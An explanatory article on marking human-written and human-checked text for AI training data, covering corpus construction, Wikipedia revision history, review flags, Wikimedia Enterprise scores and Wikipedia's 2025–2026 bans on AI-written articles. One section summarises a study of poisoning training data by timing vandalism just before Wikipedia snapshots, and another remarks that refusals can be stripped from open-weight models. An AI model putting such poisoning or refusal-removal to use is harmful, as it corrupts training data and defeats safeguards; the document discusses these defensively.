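# Marking human-written and human-checked reference text for AI training data

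## What a provenance mark on text can say, and why AI developers might want one

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns by predicting the next word across trillions of words of text, called the training corpus. Most of this text comes from the public web, with smaller parts from encyclopedias, academic papers and computer code. People wrote nearly all of it until about 2022. Since then, language models have produced a growing share of web text, and a developer who copies a page usually has no record of who or what wrote it or whether anyone checked it.

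A provenance signal is recorded evidence of who or what produced a text, when it was produced, or who checked it. Some signals are by-products of other work, such as Wikipedia's record of every saved version of an article and the account that saved it. Others are designed for the purpose, such as digital signatures, seals that declare a human author, and watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's word choices. A provenance mark is a signal that someone attaches to a text or publishes beside it.

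### How developers build a training corpus

Commercial developers publish little about their corpora, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a family of open models, describes how a corpus was processed from raw web pages into the finished mix.

First, automated programs called crawlers follow links and save a copy of each page. The Olmo team took its web text from 104 snapshots, up to the end of 2024, made by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies the web and gives the copies away. Software then extracted the readable text and discarded the HTML code around it. This step generally removes a date or an author's name that appeared only in the code.

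That left 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, very short or repetitive pages and everything not in English, which reduced the number to 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates reduced it to 9.7 billion. Where several pages were nearly identical, the team kept the most recently crawled copy, which makes it harder to show later that a text is old.

Next, a classifier, a small program that learns from examples of good and bad text, scored every document for quality. The good examples came from four collections. One contains plain-language answers from the forum Reddit, and the other three consist largely of chatbot output or conversations with chatbots. The score therefore measures how closely a page resembles a clear, helpful answer. A high score is not evidence that a human wrote the page, and fluent AI text may well score higher than an awkward page by an expert.

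The last step was weighting. The team sorted the web pages by topic and quality, trained many tiny models on different mixtures to see which worked best, discarded the weakest pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The resulting mix contained 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about three quarters of them from the web.

### Why reference works get extra weight

Encyclopedias are tiny compared with the web, so they have little effect on a model unless developers repeat them or save them for a point in training when they matter more. *Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024) gives the usual reasons for doing this with Wikipedia: its articles are well written, and their length gives a model a lot of context to learn from. Unlike most other large bodies of free text, Wikipedia also has rules that require its editors to keep a neutral point of view, cite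 sources and avoid original research.

The chip maker NVIDIA uses more of such text late in training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a run of 25 trillion tokens in which the mix shifted in the last fifth towards sources that NVIDIA rates as high quality, such as Wikipedia. The other method is to repeat the text. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, researchers trained a small model on each of the larger sources alone, gave more weight to the sources whose models did well, and assumed that the small sources were good. Text from Wikipedia and its sister projects appeared in the mix six times and made up 8.6% of it.

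The practice is not universal. In the main Olmo mix, Wikipedia and its textbook project Wikibooks account for 0.04% of the tokens, roughly their natural share. Reference text can also influence a model indirectly. The Olmo team had a language model write reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages, and used 3 billion tokens of the result in a later, shorter training stage, more than the 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in the main mix. *DunbaaBERT* (2026), which presents a model for Urdu, used Urdu Wikipedia as the standard for filtering noisier text. A mistake in an encyclopedia, or a stylistic habit of machine-written text, can spread by any of these routes.

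### AI text in the sources

AI-generated text now enters the sources from which later models learn. A false statement from one model can become training text for the next, and some researchers also fear model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when models learn over several generations from earlier models' output. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and ran detectors on them, programs that estimate from the wording alone whether a text was machine-generated. After correcting for the detectors' errors, it estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. Since January 2025 the share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year, against 4.6 in the two years before. The sources that developers trust most are also affected, but less. The same study put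 the share at 11.6% on the few hundred most central sites, a group that includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), which used one detector and did not correct for its errors, put the share at about 1% for .edu and .gov pages and 9% for .com pages. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* puts the effect on Wikipedia at roughly 1% in certain categories of article.

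Developers do not necessarily object to AI text as such. Well over half of the data in the Olmo team's later training stage was synthetic, meaning model output that a developer makes or selects on purpose. The developer knows which model produced it and from what instructions, and can test whether it helps. A crawl can also pick up unverified AI text, which someone has published without a person having checked it against sources, and this text comes with none of that information. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) lists avoiding such accidental leakage among the reasons developers need provenance records.

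Without marks, a developer who wants to avoid AI text can run a detector or exclude recent text. The Wikipedia copy in the Olmo corpus dates from March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. The team reused it from an earlier corpus, so the early date may be accidental. A cut-off like that excludes nearly all AI text, but also every correction human editors have made since.

### Three claims that a mark can support

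A mark may be evidence that a person wrote a text, that a person checked it, or that it existed by a certain date. "Human-written" means that a person composed the words, whether or not they are accurate. "Human-verified" means that a person checked the words against sources, whoever or whatever wrote them. People often confuse these claims, and an invented example shows why they should not. Suppose an encyclopedia has an entry on Arlow Bridge, and a printed county history correctly records that the bridge replaced a ferry, opened in 1874 and closed in 1931.

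| Version | How it came about | Text as published |
|---|---|---|
| Human, checked | A local historian writes it with the book open | Arlow Bridge opened in 1874 and replaced a ferry. It closed in 1931. |
| Human, unchecked | A resident writes it from memory and swaps two digits | Arlow Bridge opened in 1847 and replaced a ferry. It closed in 1931. |
| AI, checked | A chatbot drafts it with a wrong year; an editor compares the draft with the book and corrects it | Opened in 1874, Arlow Bridge took the place of an earlier ferry and remained in use until 1931. |
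| AI, unchecked | Someone posts the chatbot's draft as it came | Opened in 1876, Arlow Bridge took the place of an earlier ferry and remained in use until 1931. |

A developer who accepts only human-written text takes in the wrong year, 1847, and rejects a correct paragraph. One who accepts only human-verified text gets both correct paragraphs, including the one in a chatbot's phrasing. The better rule depends on which problem the developer wants to avoid. Checking matters most for keeping out false statements, but authorship may matter more for avoiding model collapse, where part of the concern is that the language itself becomes less varied.

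Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* treats AI use and accuracy as separate questions. The organisation runs programmes in which students and scholars write for Wikipedia. Its staff ran an AI-text detector over 3,078 new articles from those programmes, and the detector flagged 178. The staff did not regard AI use as a problem in itself if the content was accurate, so they still had to check whether it was.

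The date claim is independent of both. An archived copy from 2015 would show that no modern chatbot wrote the resident's paragraph, but not whether the paragraph is right about the bridge, which opened in 1874. For text from before late 2022, an early date is good indirect evidence of a human author, because so little AI text existed then. A date in 2026 is compatible with all four versions. A developer also can't rely on the page itself for the date. Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of crawled pages, and a publisher can enter any date, so the claim needs a record kept by someone else.

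Authorship and checking also come in degrees, which a mark with a single yes-or-no field can't record. A person may write a paragraph and have a chatbot edit it, and Visokay and colleagues count such text together with text that a model wrote entirely. An editor may look up the year but not check the detail about the ferry.

### Marks on human text and marks on AI text

A seal of human authorship marks text that people wrote, and a watermark marks text that a model wrote. Both divide text into two groups, but a missing mark means something different in each case.

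If 24 of 100 pages contain AI text, as in the estimate for August 2026, and AI companies watermark half of those 24, a developer who drops the marked pages keeps 88, assuming every watermark survives. Of those 88 pages, 12 contain AI text, so the share falls from 24% to about 14%. Nobody can treat a remaining page as human-written just because it has no watermark.

Now suppose that there are no watermarks, and that the writers of 5 of the 76 human pages attach an honest seal. Of the 95 pages without a seal, 24 contain AI text. That is 25%, compared with 24% of all pages, so a missing seal is almost no evidence that a page contains AI text. Most people will never have heard of the scheme, and those who wrote before it began could not have used it. The five sealed pages contain no AI text, but a developer who trains only on them loses the other 71 pages of human writing.

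The incentives also differ, because someone passing off AI text as their own has reason to forge a seal but to remove a watermark. Longpre and colleagues note that watermarks are vulnerable to removal, especially in text. A rule covering a whole site, such as Wikipedia's ban on AI-written articles, acts like a seal on every page, and its value depends on how well the site enforces it.

### Provenance and permission

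Websites already send AI developers another kind of signal, which is easy to mistake for provenance. A robots.txt file lists the parts of a site that crawlers should stay out of. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a more detailed version for AI. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, propose short labels such as "train-ai=n", which a publisher can use to ask developers not to train generative models on a text. If a publisher states nothing, its preference counts as unknown, and if two statements conflict, the refusal applies. The draft contains no means of enforcement. According to the chairs' slides from an IETF meeting, a final round of review failed and the target date slipped by a year, to August 2026. The draft from that month still lacks the working group's consensus.

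These permission signals show whether a developer may use a text, but they are not evidence of where it came from. A developer who respects them would train on a site full of unchecked AI articles if it published "train-ai=y", and would leave out a newspaper whose reporters write every word if it published "train-ai=n".

Marks of authorship are unlikely to be easier for software to read than Creative Commons licences, which authors use to permit reuse, because the marks are newer and less uniform. The licences have had standard names for more than twenty years, but software still could not find them reliably enough for *The Common Pile v0.1*, whose team checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept 537. Many sites show the licence only as an image, and others apply it to only some of their content.

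### Four questions for any mark

A provenance mark can link text to an account or signer without proving that a person wrote it. An entry in Wikipedia's edit history is evidence that a certain account saved certain words at a certain time, but the account's owner may have pasted them from a chatbot. A content credential, a signed record of a file's origin and edits, ties a statement to whoever signed it, but the statement can still be false.

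People can forge a provenance mark, strip it off or apply it carelessly, and the damage differs. A forged mark lets AI text into the corpus as if a person had written or checked it. A detector that wrongly flags a human writer keeps good text out and may also harm the writer.

A provenance mark that readers can see on a page may not reach the AI developer. It may be lost during text extraction, or when the developer keeps a newer copy and discards the signed one. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's data service for companies, avoids this by sending information about the latest edit and its editor in the same package as each article. The Olmo team, by contrast, worked from a Wikipedia copy that software had reduced to plain text.

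Software can time-stamp a million pages with almost no human effort, but the editor who changed 1876 to 1874 had to find the county history and open it.

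## Wikipedia's edit history and the scores built on it

On Wikipedia, a correction like the one from 1876 to 1874 leaves a permanent record. Each time someone publishes a change, the software saves the whole page as a new revision and keeps the earlier ones. Anyone can read every revision unless administrators have hidden it or deleted the page.

### What one revision stores

A revision is the full text of a page with a short record attached. In *WPTokens*, Joubert (2026) processed the entire history of French Wikipedia up to April 2026 into a database that includes most of that record: the revision's number, the previous revision's number, the time, the account, the size, a flag for minor edits, and a hash, a short code computed from the text. Two revisions with identical text have the same hash. Wikipedia also stores the editor's comment explaining the change, if there was one, and tags,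 short labels such as the one for edits made on a phone.

The server sets the time of each revision, so an editor cannot backdate a text. A revision is therefore strong evidence that its words existed by that date. The account name is less informative because it is usually a pseudonym, and 15.4% of the French revisions came from people without an account, whom Joubert could identify only by IP address.

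Hashes make it easy to find reverts, in which an editor undoes recent changes by restoring an older version. If a revision has the same hash as one of the 15 before it, Joubert counts it as a revert and the revisions in between as reverted. By this rule, editors reverted 5.3% of the 153.6 million revisions. The rule misses partial reverts, where someone removes only some of the new text.

### Tracing a sentence to the edit that added it

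Articles on French Wikipedia have 56 revisions on average, so a page copied today may mix sentences from many dates and accounts. A reader can find the origin of one sentence by pasting it into WikiBlame, which searches the old revisions for the first one that contains it, but a developer would find it harder to trace every word in the encyclopedia.

The obvious method, comparing each revision with the one before it and crediting any new words to the account that saved them, can give text the wrong author and date. If a vandal deletes the paragraph on Arlow Bridge and a second editor puts it back, the comparison credits the second editor with the whole paragraph and dates it to the repair. Moving a paragraph within the article can cause the same mistake. To avoid this, de Alfaro and Shavlovsky (2012), in *Attributing Authorship of Revisioned Content*, compared each new revision with the page's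 entire history and looked for matches that were unlikely to be coincidences.

Flöck and Acosta (2014) introduced a faster method in *WikiWho*. Their program splits a revision into paragraphs and checks whether an earlier revision had an identical one. It then splits the unmatched paragraphs into sentences and repeats the check. Only the unmatched sentences need a slow word-by-word comparison. For *TokTrack*, Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta (2017) ran WikiWho over all of English Wikipedia up to October 2016, which took 25 days on a server with 20 processor cores. The resulting dataset lists 13.5 billion words and punctuation marks, each with the revision that introduced it and every later revision that deleted or restored it. They put WikiWho's accuracy at 95% of words, compared with about 50% in a small test of an older system.

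WikiWho treats each article separately, so when an editor moves a paragraph to another article, its words get the date of the move and old text can look new. For a developer who wants text from before ChatGPT, this error is less harmful than making new text look old, because it leaves out some human writing but lets in no AI text.

Joubert tracks whole sentences instead of words. Two versions count as the same sentence if the distance between them is at most 0.5, where

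distance = 1 − 2 × (matching characters) / (characters in both versions together).

The chatbot's sentence about Arlow Bridge has 95 characters, and the correction to 1874 changes one of them. The distance is 1 − 188/190, or about 0.01, so the database treats it as the same sentence and adds an update by a second account. WikiWho would credit "1874" to the editor with the county history and every other word to the account that posted the draft.

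The choice matters for dating because, under Joubert's rule, a sentence from 2015 can keep its identity after someone has replaced almost half of its characters with a chatbot's wording. A developer who wants evidence of human writing therefore needs the dates of individual words. The developer could then take the current copy of Wikipedia, accept all the words that date from before ChatGPT and treat only the newer ones with suspicion, rather than choose between an old copy and a current one, as the Olmo team in effect did.

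The edit history shows which account added the newer words, but not whether its owner typed them or pasted them from a chatbot. The server receives the same block of text either way and keeps no record of keystrokes. An editor may disclose chatbot use in the edit comment, but someone who wants to hide it can leave the comment blank. A long, polished paragraph added in a single edit is weak evidence of chatbot use, since many careful writers draft elsewhere first. The revision also doesn't show whether the editor opened any of the cited sources.

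### Sighted revisions and pending changes

Some language editions add a review mark to the record using FlaggedRevs, an extension the Wikimedia Foundation developed with its German chapter. German Wikipedia switched it on in May 2008. According to *Sighted revisions introduced on the German Wikipedia* (2008) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, readers who are not logged in see the latest "sighted" revision by default, while logged-in users see the newest revision, sighted or not.

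*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) describes how most editions set it up. The software divides users into trusted and untrusted groups. People without an account are always untrusted, while registered editors become trusted automatically once they pass thresholds that each community sets. An untrusted user's edit waits until a trusted user has checked it for vandalism and obvious mistakes. The software generally marks a trusted user's own edits as sighted as soon as they are saved. A sighted mark can therefore mean that a second person checked the text, or only that its author is a trusted user.

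Tran and colleagues studied 17 language editions and found that the system was very effective at keeping bad edits out of public view. They found little evidence that it reduced overall activity, though it may have discouraged people without accounts. It did not measurably improve the edits people submitted.

German Wikipedia's *Page review statistics* for 29 June 2024 list 22,025 users with the right to approve edits. All but 119 of the site's 2,922,105 articles had a sighted (approved) revision, and 7,579 had newer edits waiting for review. Reviewers checked half of the edits by people who were not logged in within half an hour, but the slowest 5% waited more than three and a half days. On pages then in the queue, the oldest pending edit had been waiting for an average of 12 days and 17 hours. This figure is much higher because easy cases leave the queue quickly while awkward ones pile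 up.

The mark is weak evidence of accuracy, as an investigation by a German newspaper shows. Smallbones and Kolbe (2025), in *How bad (or good) is Wikipedia?*, describe how the Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung picked more than 1,000 German articles at random, had an AI look for suspicious statements and gave its findings to the paper's archive staff. An article counted as faulty only if two people were convinced that something in it was wrong. More than a third of the articles were faulty by this standard. At least 20% contained outdated information, and almost as many contained something that had never been correct. The newspaper made some mistakes of its own, including one about the route of a Scottish road, but a few of those would not change the overall result. Almost every German article has a sighted revision, so sighting evidently does not catch errors of this kind.

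The mark also doesn't record anything about authorship. Since February 2026, German Wikipedia has prohibited text that language models wrote or edited, as The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports. A reviewer may well reject an edit that looks machine-written, but the mark is the same whether or not the reviewer considered how the text was written.

English Wikipedia uses the same software, under the name "pending changes", on relatively few articles. Administrators switch it on for individual pages with persistent vandalism, libel or copyright violations. In 2016 editors overwhelmingly rejected a proposal to extend it to all articles. On a page with pending changes, edits by new and unregistered users wait for a reviewer, a role that administrators grant on request. Wikipedia's information page on pending changes describes the review as a "quick check" for obvious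 problems and states that acceptance is not an endorsement. As of February 2025 the review queue was usually empty.

In the English version, the page history separates revisions that the software accepted automatically from those that a named reviewer accepted, so a developer can exclude the automatic ones. But when an administrator switches pending changes off or lets the setting expire, the page history permanently loses these labels for past edits, so a developer who wants them has to collect them while the protection lasts.

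### The signals that Wikimedia Enterprise sells

Wikimedia Enterprise calls the information it sends with each article "credibility signals". Some are plain facts from the wiki. The protection field shows which accounts may edit the page and until when. The editor fields show how many edits the editor's account has made, when it started, which user groups it belongs to and whether it is a bot (a program that edits under its own account).

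Other fields record volunteers' judgements. On English Wikipedia, the service counts the notices editors have added to an article to request a citation, a clarification, an update or more neutral treatment. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* also describes a "noindex" field for new articles. Wikipedia keeps an article out of search engines for its first 90 days unless a volunteer reviews it sooner. After 90 days the block ends automatically, so an older article without it may never have been reviewed.

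The absence of a notice is similarly uninformative. The Frankfurt newspaper reported that about 8,000 German articles carried a notice that they were out of date, but its sample suggested that more than 600,000 should have one. If that is right, at least 98% of the outdated articles had no such notice.

The remaining signals come from machine-learning models. Revert risk estimates how likely editors are to undo a revision. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes how Wikimedia researchers built a model to estimate it. They collected edits in 47 languages from the first half of 2022 and recorded which ones editors had reverted. Four small language models learned to predict reverts from inserted, removed and changed text and the page title. A final program combined their outputs with the size of the edit, the language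 and, in some versions, information about the user.

Three details of this design matter to a developer worried about AI text. The training edits all date from before ChatGPT, so the model learned from what editors rejected then, which was mostly vandalism and clumsy writing, not fluent text with a false date in it. The researchers also left out edits that create a page, which is how an entirely AI-written article would arrive. Finally, information about the user can make such a model unfair to newcomers. An earlier Wikimedia system had this bias, and the researchers tried to reduce it by training one version only on edits from people without accounts. The model behind Enterprise's score may have changed since 2023, but any model that learns from past reverts can recognise only the kinds of text that editors used to revert.

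Two more scores concern footnotes. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Parsing Wikipedia References with Quality Scoring Models* explains that "reference need" is higher when more of the text lacks needed citations. The post's sample value, 0.318, would fit an article where 7 of 22 sentences need a citation and have none. "Reference risk" estimates how unreliable the existing sources are, based partly on how long websites tend to last as sources in articles. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024) found some support for this idea in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, where they tried to predict from edit histories alone which websites English Wikipedia's editors had rated as reliable. How long a site stayed in articles was among the best predictors. For English articles on climate change, their model identified 83% of the unreliable sites, but results varied in small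 languages, where fewer people edit.

A developer would have trouble choosing a cut-off for reference risk. The sample score in Enterprise's post is 0.743, but a chart in the same post shows average risk below 0.01 throughout the 2010s. The chart comes from earlier research that measured the share of citations to sources editors consider unreliable, so the two numbers are probably on different scales. Neither score measures whether a source supports the sentence that cites it.

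### The 2024 Summer Olympics example

To show what customers receive, Wikimedia Enterprise published the signals for one revision of the English article on the 2024 Summer Olympics.

| Signal | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Edits only by "autoconfirmed" accounts, until 17 August 2024 | Administrators had locked out new and unregistered users |
| Comment | An attempt to simplify one cell of the summary box | The editor's own account of the change |
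| Editor | 1,632 edits since October 2022, "extended confirmed" | An experienced contributor |
| Revert risk | 0.72, prediction "true" | The model classed the edit as likely to be reverted |
| Maintenance notices | None | No counted requests for citations or updates |
| Watchers | 527 | Accounts that have put the page on their watchlist |

An experienced editor made a small layout change to a protected page and left a sensible comment, but the model still gave the edit a 72% chance of being reverted. The example does not show why the score was so high. The page was busy at the time, and in the published design the title alone can raise the score if editors often revert changes to similar pages.

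The score of 0.72 may also overstate the risk. Reverted edits are rare, so Trokhymovych and colleagues gave them extra weight in training, roughly as if half of all edits were reverted. A model trained this way overstates the risk for ordinary edits. A score of 0.72 against 0.28 means that the edit fits the pattern of reverted edits about 2.6 times as well as the pattern of other edits. If editors revert one edit in 20, the odds before looking at the edit are 1 to 19, and the score raises them to 2.6 to 19, a probability of about 12%. Whether the same correction applies to Enterprise's score depends on how the company trained and adjusted its model, but either way a developer would need to compare the scores with actual reverts before treating 0.72 as a probability.

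No field marks text as human-written. The closest is the bot field, but it describes the account, so chatbot output that a person pastes through an ordinary account isn't marked as a bot's. The sighted mark is also missing, so a developer who wants it for German articles would have to get it from the wiki.

Wikimedia Enterprise says in its help centre that the signals are "not filters, rankings, or value judgements" and that no AI is deciding what is accurate or true. It says the signals turn the context that editors use for their own decisions into data, and that the customer decides what to do with it.

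### Survival time as evidence

According to the post with the Olympics example, a single revision, even by the most trusted editor, is not much evidence of quality, and trust can grow only as further revisions follow. Text that has stayed in an article while other people edited around it therefore has some evidence of quality that new text lacks. None of the fields captures this directly.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines the copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikimedia publishes at regular intervals, which most developers use. If a vandal changes an article just before the copying program reaches it, the false text stays in the copy even if an editor repairs the live page minutes later. Attackers can do this on purpose because the timing is predictable. The researchers proposed that Wikimedia hold each copy back for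 a while and apply any repairs by trusted editors before releasing it. They estimated that on English Wikipedia, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reverts caught in time from 50% to 90%.

Suppose that editors will eventually revert 53 of every 1,000 new edits, as on French Wikipedia. A copy made five minutes after each edit would contain about 27 of those 53, and a copy made a day after each edit would contain about 5. A developer can get most of the benefit of waiting without Wikimedia's help, by taking the revision that was current a day or more ago and checking whether anyone has reverted it since.

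Those percentages cover only the edits that somebody eventually reverted. An error that nobody notices stays in the article indefinitely. The Frankfurt newspaper found that German Wikipedia still gave a 2009 figure for the number of Levi's shops, which was about 16 years out of date. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could target quiet articles or small languages, or make changes too subtle for a reviewer to spot.

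Survival is therefore better evidence on a page that people read critically. The Olympics article has 527 watchers, so several people probably saw each change. Most articles get far less attention. German Wikipedia has about half as many volunteers as in 2008 and four times as many articles, so each volunteer has about eight times as many to look after.

Most vandalism is gone within a day, but a fluent paragraph from a chatbot may stand for months because nothing about it looks wrong. Surviving for months is therefore weaker evidence that a person wrote the text than a date before ChatGPT's release.

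### A filter a developer could build

With these signals a developer could set up a simple filter for the latest revision of each article. It might keep the revision if all of the following are true:

- it is sighted, or it is more than seven days old;
- its revert risk is below 0.5;
- its reference need is below 0.4.

The third limit is already strict. In the research that Enterprise cites, randomly chosen English articles had an average reference need of about 0.39 in 2020, so the filter could well drop close to half of them. The table applies the filter to six cases, using guessed scores for all but the Olympics edit.

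| Text | Likely signals | Filter | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joke that an unregistered user added an hour ago | Not sighted, high revert risk | Drops | Drop |
| The chatbot's Arlow Bridge text after an editor has corrected the year and cited the county history | More than seven days old, low scores | Keeps | Keep |
| A new article that an experienced German editor pasted from a chatbot, with footnotes that do not support it | Sighted automatically, low reference need, low or meaningless revert risk | Keeps | Drop |
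| The number of Levi's shops in 2009, presented as current | Sighted, old | Keeps | Update or drop |
| The local historian's correct paragraph on Arlow Bridge, without footnotes | High reference need | Drops | Keep |
| The Olympics edit | Revert risk 0.72 | Drops | Probably keep |

The filter works well against vandalism, which most of its parts were designed to catch. The third case is the worst for a developer worried about unchecked AI text, because the article passes every test even though only its author has read it. Counting only sightings by a second person would merely delay the article's acceptance by a week, after which it would pass under the age rule. Requiring both a second person's sighting and seven days would be stricter, but it would also exclude much good work by trusted editors, whose edits rarely get a separate review.

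Some of the wrongly dropped text is easier to recover. The Olympics article has more than 214,000 characters, and the filter as described would discard all of them because of one cell in a summary box. Enterprise suggests using the revert score to decide whether to take the newest edit or wait for the next revision. A developer who does this keeps the previous version of the article and loses only the edit.

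The age rule has a similar flaw. On English Wikipedia, where most articles have no sighted mark, a revision has to be more than seven days old to pass, and a popular article may never go seven days without an edit. The filter would exclude some of the most closely watched pages and keep pages that nobody has edited for years. Applying the rule to each word, with dates from WikiWho, would fix this by letting the developer keep everything in the Olympics article that had survived for a week and leave out only the newer text.

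## Wikipedia's ban on AI-written articles and how it is enforced

An article that an experienced editor pastes from a chatbot would pass such a filter, even though German Wikipedia has banned such text since February 2026, English Wikipedia since March and Ukrainian Wikipedia since May. These rules cover whether a person or a chatbot wrote the text, which the edit history does not record, so a developer might hope to treat every article written under them as human-written. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the rules allow and how many violations volunteers find.

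### From new articles to all article text

Until late 2025, English Wikipedia had no general rule about writing articles with AI. According to the volunteer-maintained page *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, existing policies already covered many of the concerns. For example, an invented fact breaks the rule on citing sources whether a chatbot or a person invented it.

Wikipedia's first general guideline on writing articles with large language models dates from 24 November 2025 (Willison, 2025). It was originally two sentences long. It described the models as useful tools that are bad at creating entirely new articles, and told editors not to use them to generate new articles "from scratch". Editors could still have a chatbot add five paragraphs to an existing article or rewrite all of it. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many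 editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder.

Ellia Lebleu, a volunteer editor, proposed the replacement, which the community adopted on 20 March 2026. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now bars editors from using a model to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Maiberg reports a vote of 40 to 2 in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, while other accounts give 44 to 2. Adair's figure of "more than 40 editors" is consistent with both. The result was clear on either count, though a few dozen people decided it for the whole site.

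The first exception lets editors ask a model for corrections to their own writing, provided they review each suggestion and the model adds no content of its own. Adair quoted this exception on 23 March as covering "refinements". The wording had changed to "basic copyedits" by the time Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted it on 27 March, which leaves less room for editors to have a chatbot polish a whole article. The second exception is translation from another language's Wikipedia.

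For the invented entry on Arlow Bridge, the rule forbids the chatbot's draft even after an editor has used the county history to correct the year. The rule does not forbid the resident's paragraph with the wrong year, although other rules would let an editor remove it for lack of a source.

### The German and Ukrainian rules

German Wikipedia decided first and by a narrower margin. Almost two-thirds of participants supported the proposal, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The Ukrainian rule, described in InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026), closely resembles the English one.

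| Edition and date | What editors may not do with a model | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| English, November 2025 | Generate a new article from scratch | Anything else that the content policies allow |
| German, February 2026 | Write or edit article text | Translate, look for errors, do research |
| English, March 2026 | Generate or rewrite article text | Get basic copyedits to their own writing, translate from another Wikipedia |
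| Ukrainian, May 2026 | Generate or rewrite article text | Proofread their own writing, translate if they know both languages, find sources |

All three current rules allow machine translation, which is the largest gap for a developer who wants human-written text. On English Wikipedia, the editor must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation, and must also remove anything the model invented and check the original article's sources. The translated article should then be human-verified, but a model may have written every word of it.

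Some translators have not met that standard. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), which pays contractors to translate articles. Wikipedia editors investigated and found that OKA relied mostly on cheap labour in the Global South and had instructed its contractors to paste articles into popular chatbots. A spreadsheet for the contractors warned them not to change content without checking the chatbot's version, but a developer cannot tell from the resulting article whether the contractor followed that warning.

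### How volunteers find AI text

Volunteers in WikiProject AI Cleanup, which Lebleu co-founded in 2023, do much of the enforcement. Lebleu, a doctoral student in AI at the Inria research centre in Rennes, described the group's work in an interview that IEEE Spectrum published on 21 October 2026. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026) summarises the interview in French. AI agents wrote this summary and no person read it before publication, as the site states, so it is an example of unverified AI text that is labelled as such.

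The project began when several editors on Wikipedia's Discord server noticed that some new articles shared odd features. They used phrases such as "stands as a testament" and ended with a conclusion, which encyclopedia articles normally lack. These features made ChatGPT's text easy to spot in 2023 and early 2024. By 2025 the clues had become more structural, like too many lists of three, and no single clue was proof. Volunteers therefore also look at how accounts behave, and they are suspicious of one that posts five articles of several thousand words in five minutes, whatever the prose is like.

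The group collects its observations in Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing. Many of these signs arise because a model predicts likely words. Specific facts are statistically rare, so the model tends to replace them with general praise. The page illustrates this with "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becoming "a revolutionary titan of industry". In a real case, the article on Catalonia's statistical institute called its founding in 1989 a "pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain".

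People also write like this, and models learned it from them. The page is advice, not policy, and it advises editors not to treat the phrases themselves as the problem. Deleting "pivotal moment" and leaving the rest makes an article harder to spot as AI-written without making it more accurate.

Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* describes the next steps. A volunteer searches the site for typical phrases, preferably several at once, and then looks in the edit history for the edit that added the suspicious text. If the edit is from before 2023, a person almost certainly wrote the text. Searches turn up such old text "startlingly often", according to the guide, so the phrases alone are unreliable evidence of AI writing. The original edit may also contain stronger evidence that later editors removed, such as a chatbot's formatting codes or a remark addressed to its user.

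The volunteer then checks the text against its sources and repairs it, removes it, or adds a notice for other editors. The notice puts the article in a public category for suspected AI text, which developers can read with a program. This category is the nearest thing English Wikipedia has to a mark on AI text, but it covers only text that someone has spotted and no one has yet repaired or removed.

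Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia has also tried to reach editors before they publish. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, a Taiwanese report on the clean-up work, describes Paste Check, a feature of the site's visual editor. Text copied from a chatbot's web page can carry hidden information about where it came from. Editors who paste a long enough passage with such information from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek see a reminder and must either remove the text or give a reason for keeping it. Paste Check relies on evidence that is not in the words of the saved revision, so it works only if the hidden information survives the copying. It is likely to help most with people who do not know the rule.

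Large AI companies could also slow down casual users if they all made their models refuse to write Wikipedia articles. Claude sometimes refuses and refers to the site's rules, according to Le Fil IA. However, anyone can download an open-weight model, and people can modify these models to remove the refusal.

### What administrators can delete

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally requires a seven-day discussion. In August 2025 English Wikipedia added a faster route for obvious AI articles, as heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* reported. The rule, G15, is titled "LLM-generated pages without human review". It lets an administrator delete a page without discussion if the page contains a phrase meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your article about…", references that do not exist or make no sense, or stray technical codes left by a chatbot.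 Before relying on a bad reference, editors have to rule out innocent explanations such as a typing error or a dead link, and 林 notes that one faulty citation is not conclusive. The page's creator can contest the request and ask for a review after the deletion.

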